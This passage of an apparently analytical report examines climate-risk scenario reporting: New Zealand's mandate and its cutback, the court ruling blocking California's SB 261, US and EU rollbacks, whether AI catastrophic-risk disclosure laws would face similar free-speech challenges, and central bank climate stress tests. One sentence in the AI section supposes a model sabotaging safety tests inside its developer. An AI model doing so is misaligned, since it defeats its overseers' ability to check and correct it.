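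After the mandate, companies with higher disclosure scores had more liquid shares, but the estimated gain was close to zero for companies that had been in the bottom half for disclosure before it. The researchers suggest that investors found the experienced reporters more credible. If so, investors saw almost no value in the newcomers' mandatory disclosures, which fits the suspicion that much of the text was boilerplate.

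However, the result is fragile because a few rarely traded shares could have a large effect on the estimates. Average illiquidity in the sample is 2,751, while the median is 78. Gehricke and colleagues advise some caution because New Zealand's market is generally illiquid, but their claim that a disclosure score ten points higher fully offset the recent fall in liquidity looks too strong. In their model, a ten-point higher score is associated with a reduction in illiquidity of roughly 1,500 units, while the year effects for 2023 and 2024 are each about 14,000.

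Companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings rose across the board. Before the mandate, companies that disclosed more later got higher scores from the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), one of the rating providers. After it, disclosure no longer predicted the scores, presumably because every company was now disclosing. The evaluation presents the higher ratings as a gain for the competitiveness of New Zealand companies, and they may help these companies attract foreign investors. But they are weak evidence of better risk management, because rating providers often give credit for disclosing at all, whatever the disclosure contains.

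Neither the disclosure index nor the richness score was significantly linked to a company's carbon emissions intensity (its emissions relative to its size) a year later. The researchers point out that replacing boilers, vehicles and factories takes time, and one year is short. Emissions are also an imperfect test of the regime because its standards are about risk to the company.

### What the fund figures support

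Fund managers can sell a share in seconds, so the researchers expected any effect on capital allocation to appear in investment funds first. Many funds invest in other funds, so the researchers traced holdings through as many as seven layers to reach the 39,071 underlying companies. They then gave each fund an average score based on the ESG ratings and carbon intensity of the companies it held.

The analysis uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes after the law in funds whose managers had to report with changes in funds whose managers did not. Improvement in both groups may have a cause other than the duty to report, but any extra improvement in the mandated funds can more plausibly be attributed to that duty. The team collected data on 673 funds but dropped those with too little ESG or carbon data, leaving between 312 and 333 funds in each comparison.

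In the table below, the percentages in brackets are significance levels, and a lower level means stronger evidence that the change is not due to chance. A higher RepRisk score means more ESG risk, so a fall in the score is an improvement, as is a fall in carbon.

| Measure | Change at all funds once the mandate began | Extra change at mandated funds after the announcement | Extra change at mandated funds once the mandate began |
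|---|---|---|---|
| LSEG ESG score | +1.31 (1%) | +0.78 (10%) | +0.73 (not significant) |
| LSEG environmental score | +2.41 (1%) | +1.12 (5%) | +1.09 (10%) |
| RepRisk ESG risk | −1.82 (1%) | +0.85 (not significant) | +0.78 (not significant) |
| Carbon intensity, direct emissions and purchased energy | −32.64 (1%) | +0.15 (not significant) | +8.75 (not significant) |
| Carbon intensity, total | −310.58 (5%) | −61.29 (not significant) | +98.15 (not significant) |

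All the funds improved on every measure. Mandated funds improved more than the others only on the two LSEG scores, and the difference was small. The environmental score averages about 56, with a standard deviation of about 12 between funds, so one extra point is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Mandated funds showed no significant extra improvement in carbon intensity, and the estimates for the period after the mandate began are slightly in the wrong direction.

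Gehricke and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the mandate "is already reshaping capital allocation decisions" across New Zealand's investment industry, but the table does not support that. The shift at all funds coincided with the mandate, but also with everything else that affected global share portfolios in those years. Most of the companies these funds hold are overseas. If rating providers gave those companies higher scores, or if their revenues grew faster than their emissions, a fund would have improved without its manager selling any shares. The estimated fall in total carbon intensity (311) is also larger than the average level (291), which suggests that extreme values are distorting the carbon results.

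The researchers' reading is defensible, because managers outside the law might have copied those inside it or responded to the same clients, and comparing the two groups would then hide a real effect. But the comparison can't distinguish that possibility from no effect at all. An earlier version of the analysis, using fund scores from the data company Morningstar, gave results that the researchers call mixed. Relative to other funds, the carbon intensity of mandated funds rose after the announcement and fell by about the same amount after implementation.

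The interviews with investors fit the weak reading better. Investors found disclosures more transparent and easier to compare, but could not point to consistent changes in investment, lending or underwriting. This was partly because few people read the reports and climate risk counted for less than other financial measures. The share of responding companies that complained of a lack of demand for their disclosures rose sharply between the two surveys.

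### What the regulator found in the statements

The FMA assesses the content of climate statements, which the Otago team's scoring system could not do very well. Its first review covered 70 statements for periods ending between December 2023 and March 2024. The FMA was pleased with the effort and said the statements were broadly what it had expected, but it found something to improve in almost all of them.

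Scenario analysis was among the harder parts of the disclosures. Some statements had no scenario narratives, and others had narratives of only one or two sentences. Some listed assumptions about a future year without explaining how the world would get there. A company needs that sequence of events to plan. A port, for example, can do little with "carbon price high, 2050", but it can plan around a carbon price that doubles in 2031 after an election and puts its largest coal customer out of business two years later.

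Some organisations appeared to make a more basic mistake, treating the 1.5°C scenario as "lower risk", the 3°C scenario as "higher risk", and the third as something in between. That ranking works for floods and heat but ignores transition risk, which tends to be higher in the cooler scenario. A company that makes this mistake considers only three levels of physical risk. The standards require scenarios with different temperatures, but a company can name those temperatures without thinking through how each future would harm it.

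The regulator also had trouble working out where scenarios came from. Most statements drew on global or national reference scenarios and on scenarios that New Zealand industries had prepared jointly. Sharing the work is sensible, and 61% of respondents to the 2025 survey had taken part in a sector-level exercise. But some organisations did not make clear how far they had relied on the shared scenarios, and some mentioned changes to them without specifying the changes. Others described at length how they had built their scenarios but said little about how they used them.

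For its second review, in August 2025, the FMA read 39 more statements and reached broadly the same conclusions. Some organisations gave long lists of risks that could apply to anyone in their industry. Others relied on the average of several climate models, which can hide serious risks. If some models predict much more rain and others much less, the average may show a slight increase, and a farm lender would miss the risk of drought.

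The third review, in May 2026, covered 62 statements from the second year of reporting. In its *2026 Climate-related Disclosures Insights Report* (2026), the Financial Markets Authority noted clearer structures, better emissions figures and fuller accounts of governance. The regulator had also brought in a climate scientist to help examine the data behind claims about physical risk. The data were often not the most appropriate for the hazard, which could lead an organisation to understate a risk or spend money in the wrong place. Chapman Tripp notes in its briefing on the review that some organisations had referred readers to the previous year's statement for their scenario analysis. That is understandable if nothing has changed, but it suggests that they did the analysis once and did not revisit it.

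The scientist's finding is the most informative in the three reviews because the scientist checked the substance. A statement can have a clear structure, a full narrative and all three temperatures and still use flood data that are wrong for the site. Counting paragraphs or answering a list of yes/no questions would not detect this error.

Even so, the regulator reviewed only published documents. In the first review, it did not request the records that organisations must keep, and it said it could not comment on whether the statements reflected what organisations were doing in practice. It did not request the records for the second review either, or for the third, according to Altiorem's summary of the 2026 review. Because it had not compared any published scenario analysis with the working papers behind it, the regulator could have missed a scenario section that was well written but hastily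 prepared.

*FMA raises the bar on climate reporting* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, calls the third review a clear turning point, from basic compliance to the quality and usefulness of disclosures. The regulator is asking harder questions but has not toughened the consequences. It plans to keep its approach educative, and Chapman Tripp reports that it has said it will do so until at least 2030 for the data and analysis behind climate hazards. Leniency makes sense while everyone is learning, but it also means that an organisation with weak physical risk analysis has little to fear from the regulator for most of the decade.

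### Consultants and costs

Many organisations had nobody who could model a scenario, so they hired consultants. Interviewees in both rounds of the Otago evaluation described relying heavily on them, especially for scenario analysis and emissions reporting, and disagreed about whether the advice was worth the money. The evaluators concluded that this reliance can limit learning inside the organisation. It also means that richer organisations can buy better analysis.

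When consultants do the thinking, the company loses much of the benefit once their contract ends and has to hire them again the next year. Hiring consultants doesn't guarantee quality either. The problems that the climate scientist identified occurred even where organisations had hired outside providers to collect and analyse data, according to MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *FMA publishes third insights report on climate-related disclosures* (2026). The law firm advises boards to check that the data and methods are fit for purpose, not only that the provider is reputable. A board without climate expertise may find that difficult.

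Reporting costs were moderate for large organisations. Most respondents in 2025 put their internal and external costs below NZ$250,000 each. Some reported between NZ$250,000 and NZ$500,000 for either, and very few reported more. Those with the highest costs had mostly started reporting because of the mandate. Organisations spending more than NZ$100,000 mostly expected their costs to stay level or fall, while those spending less expected them to stay level or rise. This suggests that much of the expense was in starting up. These sums are trivial for a bank with billions in assets, but a total of NZ$400,000 would be about 0.7 per cent of the market value of a company just above the original NZ$60 million threshold, and investors might not read the report.

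### Who answers for a scenario

Organisations relied on consultants partly because directors and senior managers worried about their legal duties. The 2021 law made directors automatically and personally liable for certain failures in their company's climate statements. The bill now before Parliament would end this automatic liability for directors of all reporting organisations, including those that must continue to report.

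Directors objected that nobody can vouch for claims about the 2050s. In *Cooling off climate reporting*, the law firm Simpson Grierson describes forward-looking climate information as inherently uncertain and expects reporting organisations to welcome the change. In *Financial markets reform*, written for the Institute of Directors, Beatson (2025) argues that uncertainty about personal liability had been making the reports less useful. A director who might have to defend every sentence in court would probably ask the lawyers to remove anything specific, leaving text that could appear in any company's report. Charnock's team found the same inclination among British finance chiefs.

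However, personal liability gives board members a strong reason to read the scenario analysis before signing it and to ask where the flood data came from. Removing that liability may make reports franker, or it may lead directors to stop reading them. The Institute of Directors represents the people who would no longer be liable, so its view of the effects needs independent support. Neither the Otago evaluation nor the FMA's reviews tested that view.

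The fear also seems partly misplaced. A company has not misled anyone if the world turns out differently from its scenarios, but it could mislead people by claiming to have done an analysis it never did, or by making a claim of resilience contradicted by its own figures. A narrower rule could protect honest speculation about the future while keeping directors responsible for statements about what the company did and found.

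The proposed law partly does this, for companies but not for directors. DLA Piper (2025) explains that organisations would still have to comply with the climate standards, and that the ban on misleading or deceptive conduct, including by omission, would still apply. But an amendment paper before the New Zealand Parliament would also exempt climate statements that meet certain conditions from a separate ban on unsubstantiated representations, which requires a company to have reasonable grounds for a claim when it makes it. Companies would struggle to show such grounds for many statements about 2050, and the exemption would protect those statements. It could equally protect a confident but unsupported claim of resilience, unless someone can show that the claim was misleading.

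### The cutback

The same bill would release more than half of the organisations the 2021 law covered. The largest group would be 66 listed companies below the new NZ$1 billion threshold, followed by 22 fund managers, according to Russell McVeagh's *Major changes to climate related disclosures announced*.

The government says that the regime discouraged companies from listing on the stock exchange and that its costs were sometimes disproportionate. The Otago cost figures partly support this for smaller companies, though by 2025 those companies had already paid for the most expensive part, learning how to produce the disclosures. The new threshold also seems higher than the problem requires. It is almost double the equivalent for the first and largest group of companies in Australia, and far above any option the business ministry consulted on in December 2024.

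In the New Zealand Government's announcement, Cameron Brewer, the responsible minister, justified releasing the health and life insurers from the mandate by saying that they "aren't directly exposed to climate risks like extreme weather events". That is true of storm damage, but life insurers also hold large investments, and heat affects health. Scenario analysis is meant to find such indirect exposures. The insurers may well be right that theirs are small, but the government has accepted this without requiring them to do the analysis.

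Releasing the fund managers oddly exempts the group in which the evaluators expected the law to affect the allocation of capital first. The only sign of an extra effect that they found also came from this group, and it was slight.

Parliament had not passed the bill by 11 September 2026, although Chapman Tripp had expected in July that it would pass before the general election. By that September date, the FMA's "no action" promise had excused most of the departing organisations for almost a year. According to MBIE, the plan would also let ministers narrow the regime further by raising the reporting thresholds by order, without a new Act, but they could not use an order to lower them.

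The Otago team plans the next round of its evaluation for 2028. It will have far fewer reporting organisations to study, but it could also study listed companies that used to do scenario analysis and no longer have to, a group it lacked the first time. If those just below the NZ$1 billion threshold continue the analysis voluntarily, that would be better evidence that they found it useful than any score out of ten.

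## Court challenges and repeals in the United States and Europe

New Zealand's government is amending its law to narrow companies' disclosure duty. In California, business groups went to court, and judges blocked a climate risk reporting law before its first reports were due. The groups argued that a state may not force companies to publish their opinions about a contested subject. A duty to publish AI risk scenarios could face the same objection, because any scenario analysis contains a good deal of opinion.

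### What SB 261 demanded

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two climate disclosure laws in October 2023. SB 253 requires companies with annual revenue above $1 billion that do business in California to report their greenhouse gas emissions each year. SB 261, the Climate-Related Financial Risk Act, covers public and private companies with revenue above $500 million. That came to about 2,675 companies, according to a court estimate cited in The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

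SB 261 required each covered company to publish a report every two years on its climate-related financial risks and what it was doing about them. The first was due by 1 January 2026. The law referred companies to the TCFD recommendations or an equivalent such as IFRS S2, which call for scenario analysis. The law was fairly lenient. A company that could not complete the report could explain the gaps, and the maximum penalty was $50,000 a year, or 0.01% of revenue for the smallest company covered.

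The US Chamber of Commerce and five other business groups sued in January 2024. According to Foley & Lardner's *Ninth Circuit Stays Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261*, the trial court dismissed all their constitutional claims except the one under the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph C.D. Cal* accused the legislature of openly using compelled speech to shame and pressure companies.

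### When a state may make a company speak

The First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. But American law requires many statements, from nutrition labels to company accounts, and courts allow most of these requirements. Courts apply one of three tests, depending on the kind of speech.

| Test | Speech it applies to | What the state must show |
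|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Purely factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own goods or services | The rule is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is not much broader than it needs to be |
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that is not commercial | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

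The most lenient test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer named Zauderer. His advertisement promised clients that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. Laws seldom survive strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, so much of the argument over SB 261 was about whether a climate risk report is commercial speech.

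California and its supporters said that it is. Investors want to know about a company's climate risks before they put money into it, and the TCFD format came largely from business. The law also did not require any particular conclusion, so a company that thought climate change posed it no financial risk could say so.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a group that supported the challenge, replied that the reports meet none of the usual tests for commercial speech, because they are not advertisements, do not refer to a particular product, and are not published out of an economic motive. It also argued that the state may not compel such reports just because companies are willing to publish them voluntarily.

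A scenario analysis fits awkwardly into these categories because it mixes several kinds of statement. Suppose the port company had to report under SB 261. It could report that its container yard flooded twice last year, which is a fact. It could also estimate that its coal terminal would lose most of its customers if the carbon price tripled. This is a conditional estimate, which the company can make without predicting that the price will triple. But the TCFD also asks whether the company's strategy is resilient, and the answer is an opinion. Choosing which futures to consider also takes judgement, particularly when they depend on what governments will do.

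### From the first injunction to the ruling

The trial judge, Otis Wright, refused to block either law in August 2025, finding that both regulate commercial speech. On 18 November 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, suspended SB 261 while it considered the appeal, but let SB 253 go ahead. The one-page order gave no reasons (Stieber, 2025, *Appeals Court Pauses California Climate Disclosure Law*) and came about six weeks before the first reports were due.

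The court gave its reasons on 9 November 2026. All three judges agreed that SB 261 probably violates the First Amendment. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges objected to requiring companies to predict uncertain events, such as future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and to judge how climate change should influence their business models. The court considered these to be value-laden judgements on a politically contested subject, made within a framework set by the state. It therefore treated the reports as non-commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny.

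The court let California enforce SB 253's requirement that companies report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It compared these figures to product warnings for investors and noted that companies did not have to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). But it blocked the requirement to report emissions by suppliers and customers, because these depend on third parties' conduct and have too weak a link to investors' decisions. One judge, Mark Bennett, would have blocked both laws entirely, according to Stempel's *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (2026).

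The ruling addressed what the challengers are likely to prove, so the constitutional question is still open. The case has gone back to Judge Wright, and the Chamber says it will seek permanent injunctions. Requests for a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal were due around 23 November, and the Supreme Court could eventually take the case.

### How convincing the ruling is

California had much stronger evidence for emissions reporting than for risk reporting. Studies showed that companies cut emissions by about 7% to 8% when they had to report them, but the state could not show that SB 261, the risk-reporting law, would reduce emissions. New Zealand's experience would not have helped the state's case. However, cutting emissions was an odd test for a law about risks to companies.

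The court's reasoning about alternatives is weaker. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that it could not achieve its aim while restricting speech less. The court suggested that California could encourage companies to report voluntarily, or publicise what they already disclose. Few companies published scenario analysis when reporting was voluntary. Incentives might persuade more of them, but probably not those with the most to hide. The court also said that California could regulate emissions directly. That would restrict speech less than requiring a report, although it would cost many of the companies far more.

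Ordinary securities law is also an awkward comparison, because it has long required listed companies to describe their main risks and any known trends likely to affect their results, and those descriptions involve prediction too. One possible distinction is that listed companies make them to people trading their shares, whereas SB 261 also covered private companies with no public investors. Another is that the court saw climate policy as politically contested, unlike, for example, a company's dependence on one supplier. Under the second distinction, the more controversial a risk became, the harder it would be to require companies to disclose it.

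### Washington drops its rule and Brussels narrows its own

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a climate disclosure rule by three votes to two in March 2024. A listed company had to describe its scenario analysis only if it had done one and had concluded from it that a climate risk was reasonably likely to have a material effect on the business. This condition gave companies that feared the results a reason not to do the analysis. The rule also protected companies from some legal claims over what they said about their scenarios.

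States and business groups sued within days, and the SEC suspended the rule in April 2024 while the courts considered it. After a change of administration, the commission voted in March 2025 to stop defending the rule, which its acting chairman called costly and intrusive. That September the appeals court put the case on hold until the SEC reconsidered the rule or resumed defending it. No company had yet been required to report under the rule.

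In Europe, lawmakers cut back the duty. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 was due to cover about 50,000 companies. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, known as the Omnibus, that would have reduced that to about 10,000, mainly by exempting companies with 1,000 employees or fewer. The final version, adopted in February 2026, also exempts companies with turnover of €450 million or less, so the number left is probably lower. Those companies must still report under double materiality.

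Supporters of the American and European cuts gave similar reasons. They objected to the cost of reporting, and the Commission estimated that the wider package would save businesses about €6.3 billion a year in administration. They also objected to duplication. European companies faced overlapping requests under several EU laws and from their banks and customers, while American critics said that existing SEC rules already covered any climate risk that mattered to investors. Critics also doubted that many people read the reports.

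The cost argument is strongest for smaller companies, as in New Zealand. Duplicate reporting is a nuisance, but governments can fix it by accepting one report for several purposes, without exempting four fifths of the companies. The European Central Bank supported simpler reporting but warned that exempting so many companies would leave gaps in the data that banks and supervisors use to assess climate risk.

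The complaint about readership has better evidence, from the New Zealand interviews and the stock market studies. But if supervisors need the information most, that is an argument for sending it to them, which can be done without publishing it.

### Would AI risk scenarios meet the same objection?

A law requiring AI developers to publish catastrophic-risk scenarios would be open to much the same challenge as SB 261. Developers would have to describe uncertain future events, judge how likely or serious they are, and say whether their own precautions are good enough. Experts disagree sharply about these questions, which have become political. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is also a bad sign for such a law. In that case, the Ninth Circuit found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they deal with certain categories of content, such as hate speech. The court treated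 those reports as non-commercial speech.

A state defending an AI disclosure law would have some better arguments than California had for SB 261. Preventing mass casualties is a more compelling interest than informing investors. Alternatives to compelled disclosure are also less plausible, because a state can estimate a factory's emissions from outside but cannot easily find out what a developer's unreleased model can do. And an AI developer would be describing the dangers of its own product, which is closer than a climate-risk report to the product warnings that courts usually allow.

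That last argument is stronger when a model sabotages safety tests inside the company that built it, because the event is part of the developer's own operations. It is weaker when a terrorist group uses a model to help design a pathogen, because the harm depends on what outsiders do, and dependence on third parties was one reason the court blocked reporting of suppliers' and customers' emissions. In either case, the state could more easily defend a requirement to report the results of tests a developer has already run, because they are facts about the past.

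The same court is already considering a free-speech challenge to an AI disclosure law. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, covering 12 topics such as where the data came from and whether it includes copyrighted material. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the state replies that the summaries contain high-level facts about a product, that they help people compare systems, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

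Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March 2026, finding that the summaries were probably commercial speech. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* describes this as the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law, but it was only preliminary, like the SB 261 decision. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, nine days after the climate ruling, and had not decided it by 28 November. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

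If xAI wins, even requirements to disclose facts about AI will be in doubt, including parts of SB 53, California's law on frontier developers' safety practices. A win for California would do less to protect a requirement to report scenarios, because AB 2013 covers what developers have already done. A court could uphold it and still treat a scenario about 2030 as opinion.

### Telling a regulator instead of the public

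A state might avoid some of these problems by having developers send their scenarios to a regulator in confidence. A company that publishes a report addresses its customers and investors in its own name, on a subject the state has chosen. A confidential filing is more like a tax return or the records a bank shows its examiners. It does not make the company take a public position, and it is hard to describe as an attempt to shame the company.

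Some case law supports the distinction. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, rejected an investment manager's free-speech objection to giving the SEC details of its holdings, partly because the SEC was the only audience. The court did not decide whether the SEC could publish them.

A reporting duty can be challenged in court even if the reports are confidential. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors, even though the state had promised to keep them private. That case was about freedom of association, so it may not carry over to risk reports. But two of its facts would still worry a regulator: the state had hardly used the lists in its investigations, and it had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential filings online.

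A duty to report confidentially would also need a different justification. California defended SB 261 mainly as a way of informing investors, which a confidential report cannot do. For AI, the state would have to argue that officials need the scenarios to oversee developers, which is more believable if an agency has the staff to read them and the power to respond. The Ninth Circuit's climate ruling concerned published reports, so it does not settle whether a state may demand the same opinions in private, or whether a regulator could later publish a summary. The summary would be in the government's own words, but developers could argue that the state was still forcing their opinions into public view.

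## Central bank climate tests in Britain and the euro area

Bank supervisors already require a form of confidential scenario reporting. The supervisor chooses the scenarios, each bank or insurer privately reports what it would lose in them, and the supervisor publishes mostly totals. Firms should report more frankly in these exercises than in company disclosures, because they cannot leave out the hot-house scenario and do not have to show investors the result. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) both published results from large exercises in 2022, but critics found the results implausibly mild.

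### Building the scenarios

Both central banks started from reference scenarios published by the NGFS, the group of central banks and supervisors. The NGFS has published long-term scenarios since 2020 and released a fifth version in 2024. Its *Guide to climate scenario analysis for central banks and supervisors* (2025) sorts the scenarios into four families by how much transition risk and physical risk they contain. The temperatures below are median estimates of warming by the end of the century.

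| Family | What governments do | Scenarios in the 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Orderly | Act early and tighten policy gradually | Low Demand (1.1°C), Net Zero 2050 (1.4°C), Below 2°C (1.8°C) |
| Disorderly | Do little more until 2030, then act abruptly | Delayed Transition (1.7°C) |
| Hot-house | Keep only today's policies, or only today's pledges | Current Policies (3.0°C), Nationally Determined Contributions (2.3°C) |
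| Too little, too late | Act late and unevenly across countries | Fragmented World (2.4°C) |

Researchers produce each scenario with a chain of models. They start from a policy assumption, such as net zero emissions by 2050, and run three integrated assessment models, which combine energy, land use and the economy. These models estimate how power stations, farms and factories would have to change to meet the target. They also produce a shadow carbon price, which is the cost of cutting the last tonne of emissions needed to meet the target. This price represents climate policy of every kind, including regulation.

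A climate model called MAGICC then converts the emissions into temperatures, and a formula called a damage function turns the rise in temperature into a loss of economic output. Finally, economists put the carbon prices and these losses into NiGEM, a model of national economies, to obtain paths for GDP, inflation and interest rates.

In the long-term scenarios, results pass along this chain in only one direction. If the economic model shows a slump that would leave companies unable to pay for wind farms, the slump doesn't change the energy models' results. All the scenarios also share middle-of-the-road assumptions about population and economic growth, so climate change slows an economy that is otherwise growing steadily.

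A bank still has to turn these paths into losses on its loans. Suppose it has lent £100 million to the port company, puts the chance of default at 2%, and would lose 40% of the loan in a default. Its expected loss is £0.8 million. If a high carbon price closes the coal terminal and raises the chance of default to 10%, the expected loss rises to £4 million. The arithmetic is easy, but the bank has to estimate how a given carbon price changes the chance of default, because the long-term scenarios do not include that information.

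### The Bank of England's exercise

Seven large banks and building societies took part in the British exercise, along with the largest life and general insurers and ten syndicates from the Lloyd's of London insurance market. The banks accounted for around 70% of British bank lending to households and businesses. According to the Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022), they worked through three thirty-year scenarios.

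In Early Action, the carbon price in Britain and the EU climbs steadily from about $30 a tonne to just under $900 by 2050. In Late Action, it stays at $30 until 2030 and then rises to over $1,000. The sudden rise causes a short recession in which British unemployment reaches 8.5%. In No Additional Action, governments introduce no new climate policies and warming reaches 3.3°C by 2050. Scientists would expect that much warming only later in the century, but the Bank brought forward damage from between 2050 and 2080 into the thirty years. It also chose a warming path at the 90th percentile of the projections.

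Banks had to estimate their loan losses and assess their biggest corporate borrowers individually, including each borrower's plans for reaching net zero. Insurers had to estimate changes in the value of their investments and in the claims they would pay. In the first round, every firm assumed it would keep its end-2020 balance sheet for all thirty years. In the second, each firm explained how it would respond.

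| | Early Action | Late Action | No Additional Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' loan losses, compared with a future without added climate risks | Higher | More than double, or about £110 billion extra | Just over 50% higher |
| Fall in the value of insurers' investments | 8% | 11% | 15% |

The losses would reduce annual profits by around 10–15% on average across firms and scenarios. The Bank concluded that firms could bear the cost of the transition without a substantial effect on their capital. However, the extra bank losses in Late Action were somewhat concentrated, with about 40% of them, or some £44 billion, coming in the first five years of the transition.

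The estimates were also very uncertain. When several banks had lent to the same company, the highest estimate of its loss rate was on average about ten times the lowest. Bank of England staff thought filling known gaps in the banks' modelling could raise projected corporate losses in No Additional Action by 40%, which would bring total bank losses to about the level in Late Action. They thought the increase in British insurance claims could be as much as four times what insurers had submitted.

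In the second round, insurers said that if flooding worsened they would raise premiums or withdraw cover, which could leave around 7% of the households they insured without insurance. Banks would then lend less against those homes. Each response makes sense for the firm, but together they would pass much of the loss to households, which a reader could not learn from any single company's climate report.

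The Bank decided not to use the results to set capital requirements, the minimum funds banks must have to absorb losses. It was still studying whether those requirements needed to change for climate risk. It also argued that capital rules were the wrong tool for cutting emissions, although the critics had complained that banks might be unprepared for losses.

### The European Central Bank's test

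The ECB's exercise was broader but asked less of most participants. S&P Global (2022) reports that 104 banks took part and that 41 of them projected losses. The ECB's *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022) describes three parts:

- a questionnaire on how each bank tested itself for climate risk;
- figures on income from 22 high-emitting industries, and on the emissions of the 15 largest borrowers in each;
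- loss projections under several scenarios, from the more advanced banks only.

The questionnaire showed that around 60% of the banks did not yet have a well-integrated way of testing for climate risk. The 22 industries provided more than 60% of the interest that banks earned from non-financial companies, but they also made up about 54% of the EU economy, and the largest shares of the income came from relatively low-emitting industries such as construction, property and retail. Banks had trouble even with basic facts, and some reported different emissions for the same borrower because they had used different data providers.

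For the loss projections, the ECB set three thirty-year scenarios (orderly, disorderly and hot-house) and three short ones: a steep rise in the carbon price over three years, a year of severe drought and heat, and a year of severe floods across Europe. The 41 banks' projected losses in the three short scenarios added up to around €70 billion.

The ECB said this figure "significantly understates the actual risk" because the scenarios included no economic downturn, the banks' data and models were rudimentary, the ECB had not added its own upward corrections, and the test covered only about a third of the 41 banks' exposures.

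In the previous year's ordinary stress test, 50 banks had projected almost €400 billion of credit and market losses, according to Sustainable Investor's *ECB climate stress tests find bank practices lacking*. Tripling the climate test's €70 billion to allow for the two thirds of exposures it left out would give about €210 billion. This estimate is crude, because those exposures probably carry different risks, but it suggests that the climate test's narrow scope could explain much of the gap between the two tests. The lack of a recession in its scenarios could explain much of the rest.

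### The charge that the tests were too mild

The news site Energy Monitor collected several versions of the criticism. Alex Pui of Commonwealth Bank and Sebastian Werner of Citi argued that ordinary stress tests include a deep recession and financial market turmoil, while NGFS scenarios follow smooth paths in five-year steps, too long to capture a sudden event. They feared that this would give banks a false sense of security. Lukasz Krebel of the New Economics Foundation, a think tank, objected that the scenarios rely on averages and leave out tipping points such as the melting of the Antarctic ice sheet. Scott Aguais, whose company produces credit risk models, said that climate change would slow economic growth and also increase volatility, which is what ruins borrowers.

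Energy Monitor wrongly presented the €70 billion as the loss in the ECB's hot-house scenario and attributed it partly to an assumption that banks would sell their most exposed assets. The figure came from the short scenarios, in which banks had to keep their balance sheets fixed. The hot-house results were, if anything, more surprising. European GDP still grew by 57% between 2021 and 2050, compared with 65% in the orderly scenario, and projected loan losses stayed below 0.2% of performing loans (those that borrowers are still repaying) in each decade.

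The best-supported part of the charge against the ECB is that its short carbon-price scenario had no recession. The EU economy still grew by 7.4% over three years, instead of 10.5%. Around the same time, the ECB analysed how the war in Ukraine might affect banks, using a gas-price shock of almost the same size and a smaller oil-price shock. That analysis also assumed lasting uncertainty and a loss of confidence, and the economy went into a long downturn. The results differed because the ECB had made different assumptions about how people would react. The charge fits the Bank of England less well, since its Late Action scenario did include a recession.

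Assuming a fixed balance sheet can make projected losses too high or too low, so its effect is less obvious than critics suggest. If a bank has to keep its 2020 loans until 2050, it cannot reduce its lending to a declining industry, and its projected losses will probably be too high. For credit cards and other consumer loans, the assumption can make later losses too low, because the riskiest borrowers default early in the scenario, the bank does not replace them, and the remaining customers look safer every year.

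Letting banks adjust their lending during a test can make projected losses too small. In the ECB's thirty-year hot-house scenario, banks planned to cut lending to the most polluting industries sharply, so they projected smaller losses in those industries than in the disorderly scenario. A single bank can leave an industry, but if all banks stop lending at once, borrowers cannot refinance and some will default sooner. Adjustment can also make results worse. When the International Monetary Fund tested Japanese banks in 2024, letting their lending change with the economy lowered their capital ratio by a further 0.1 percentage points, mainly because they lost interest income from shrinking industries.

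Neither central bank's test covered much of what might happen after the first losses. The British scenarios left out banks' trading losses, conflict and mass migration. They also left out the damage to the wider economy if households lost access to insurance and credit, although the firms' own answers suggested that some households would lose it. Omissions could also make the results more severe. In the European test, most banks ignored insurance payouts and government disaster relief, and this raised the projected drought losses.

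A short horizon hides the worst physical damage, as critics point out, but both central banks accounted for this by moving later damage forward to before 2050. Losses in their hot-house scenarios were therefore low for other reasons, partly because banks had hardly any models for physical damage and partly because of the formula that converts warming into lost output, which the next section covers.

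Most exercises elsewhere had similar weaknesses. *Climate Scenario Analysis by Jurisdictions* (2022), a joint report by the Financial Stability Board and the NGFS, surveyed 67 exercises that authorities had completed, started or planned. Many authorities said their measures of risk were probably too low. They had often left out knock-on effects and the chance that investors would all sell the same assets at once.

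### Three replies

The central banks mainly defend the tests as learning exercises. The ECB was more lenient with banks than it is in an ordinary test, and the Bank of England deliberately let firms use different methods so that they would build their own skills. That is a fair reason to accept rough figures from a first attempt, but it does little to justify being reassured by them. The Bank of England's conclusion that the costs were bearable relied on estimates that could differ tenfold for the same borrower.

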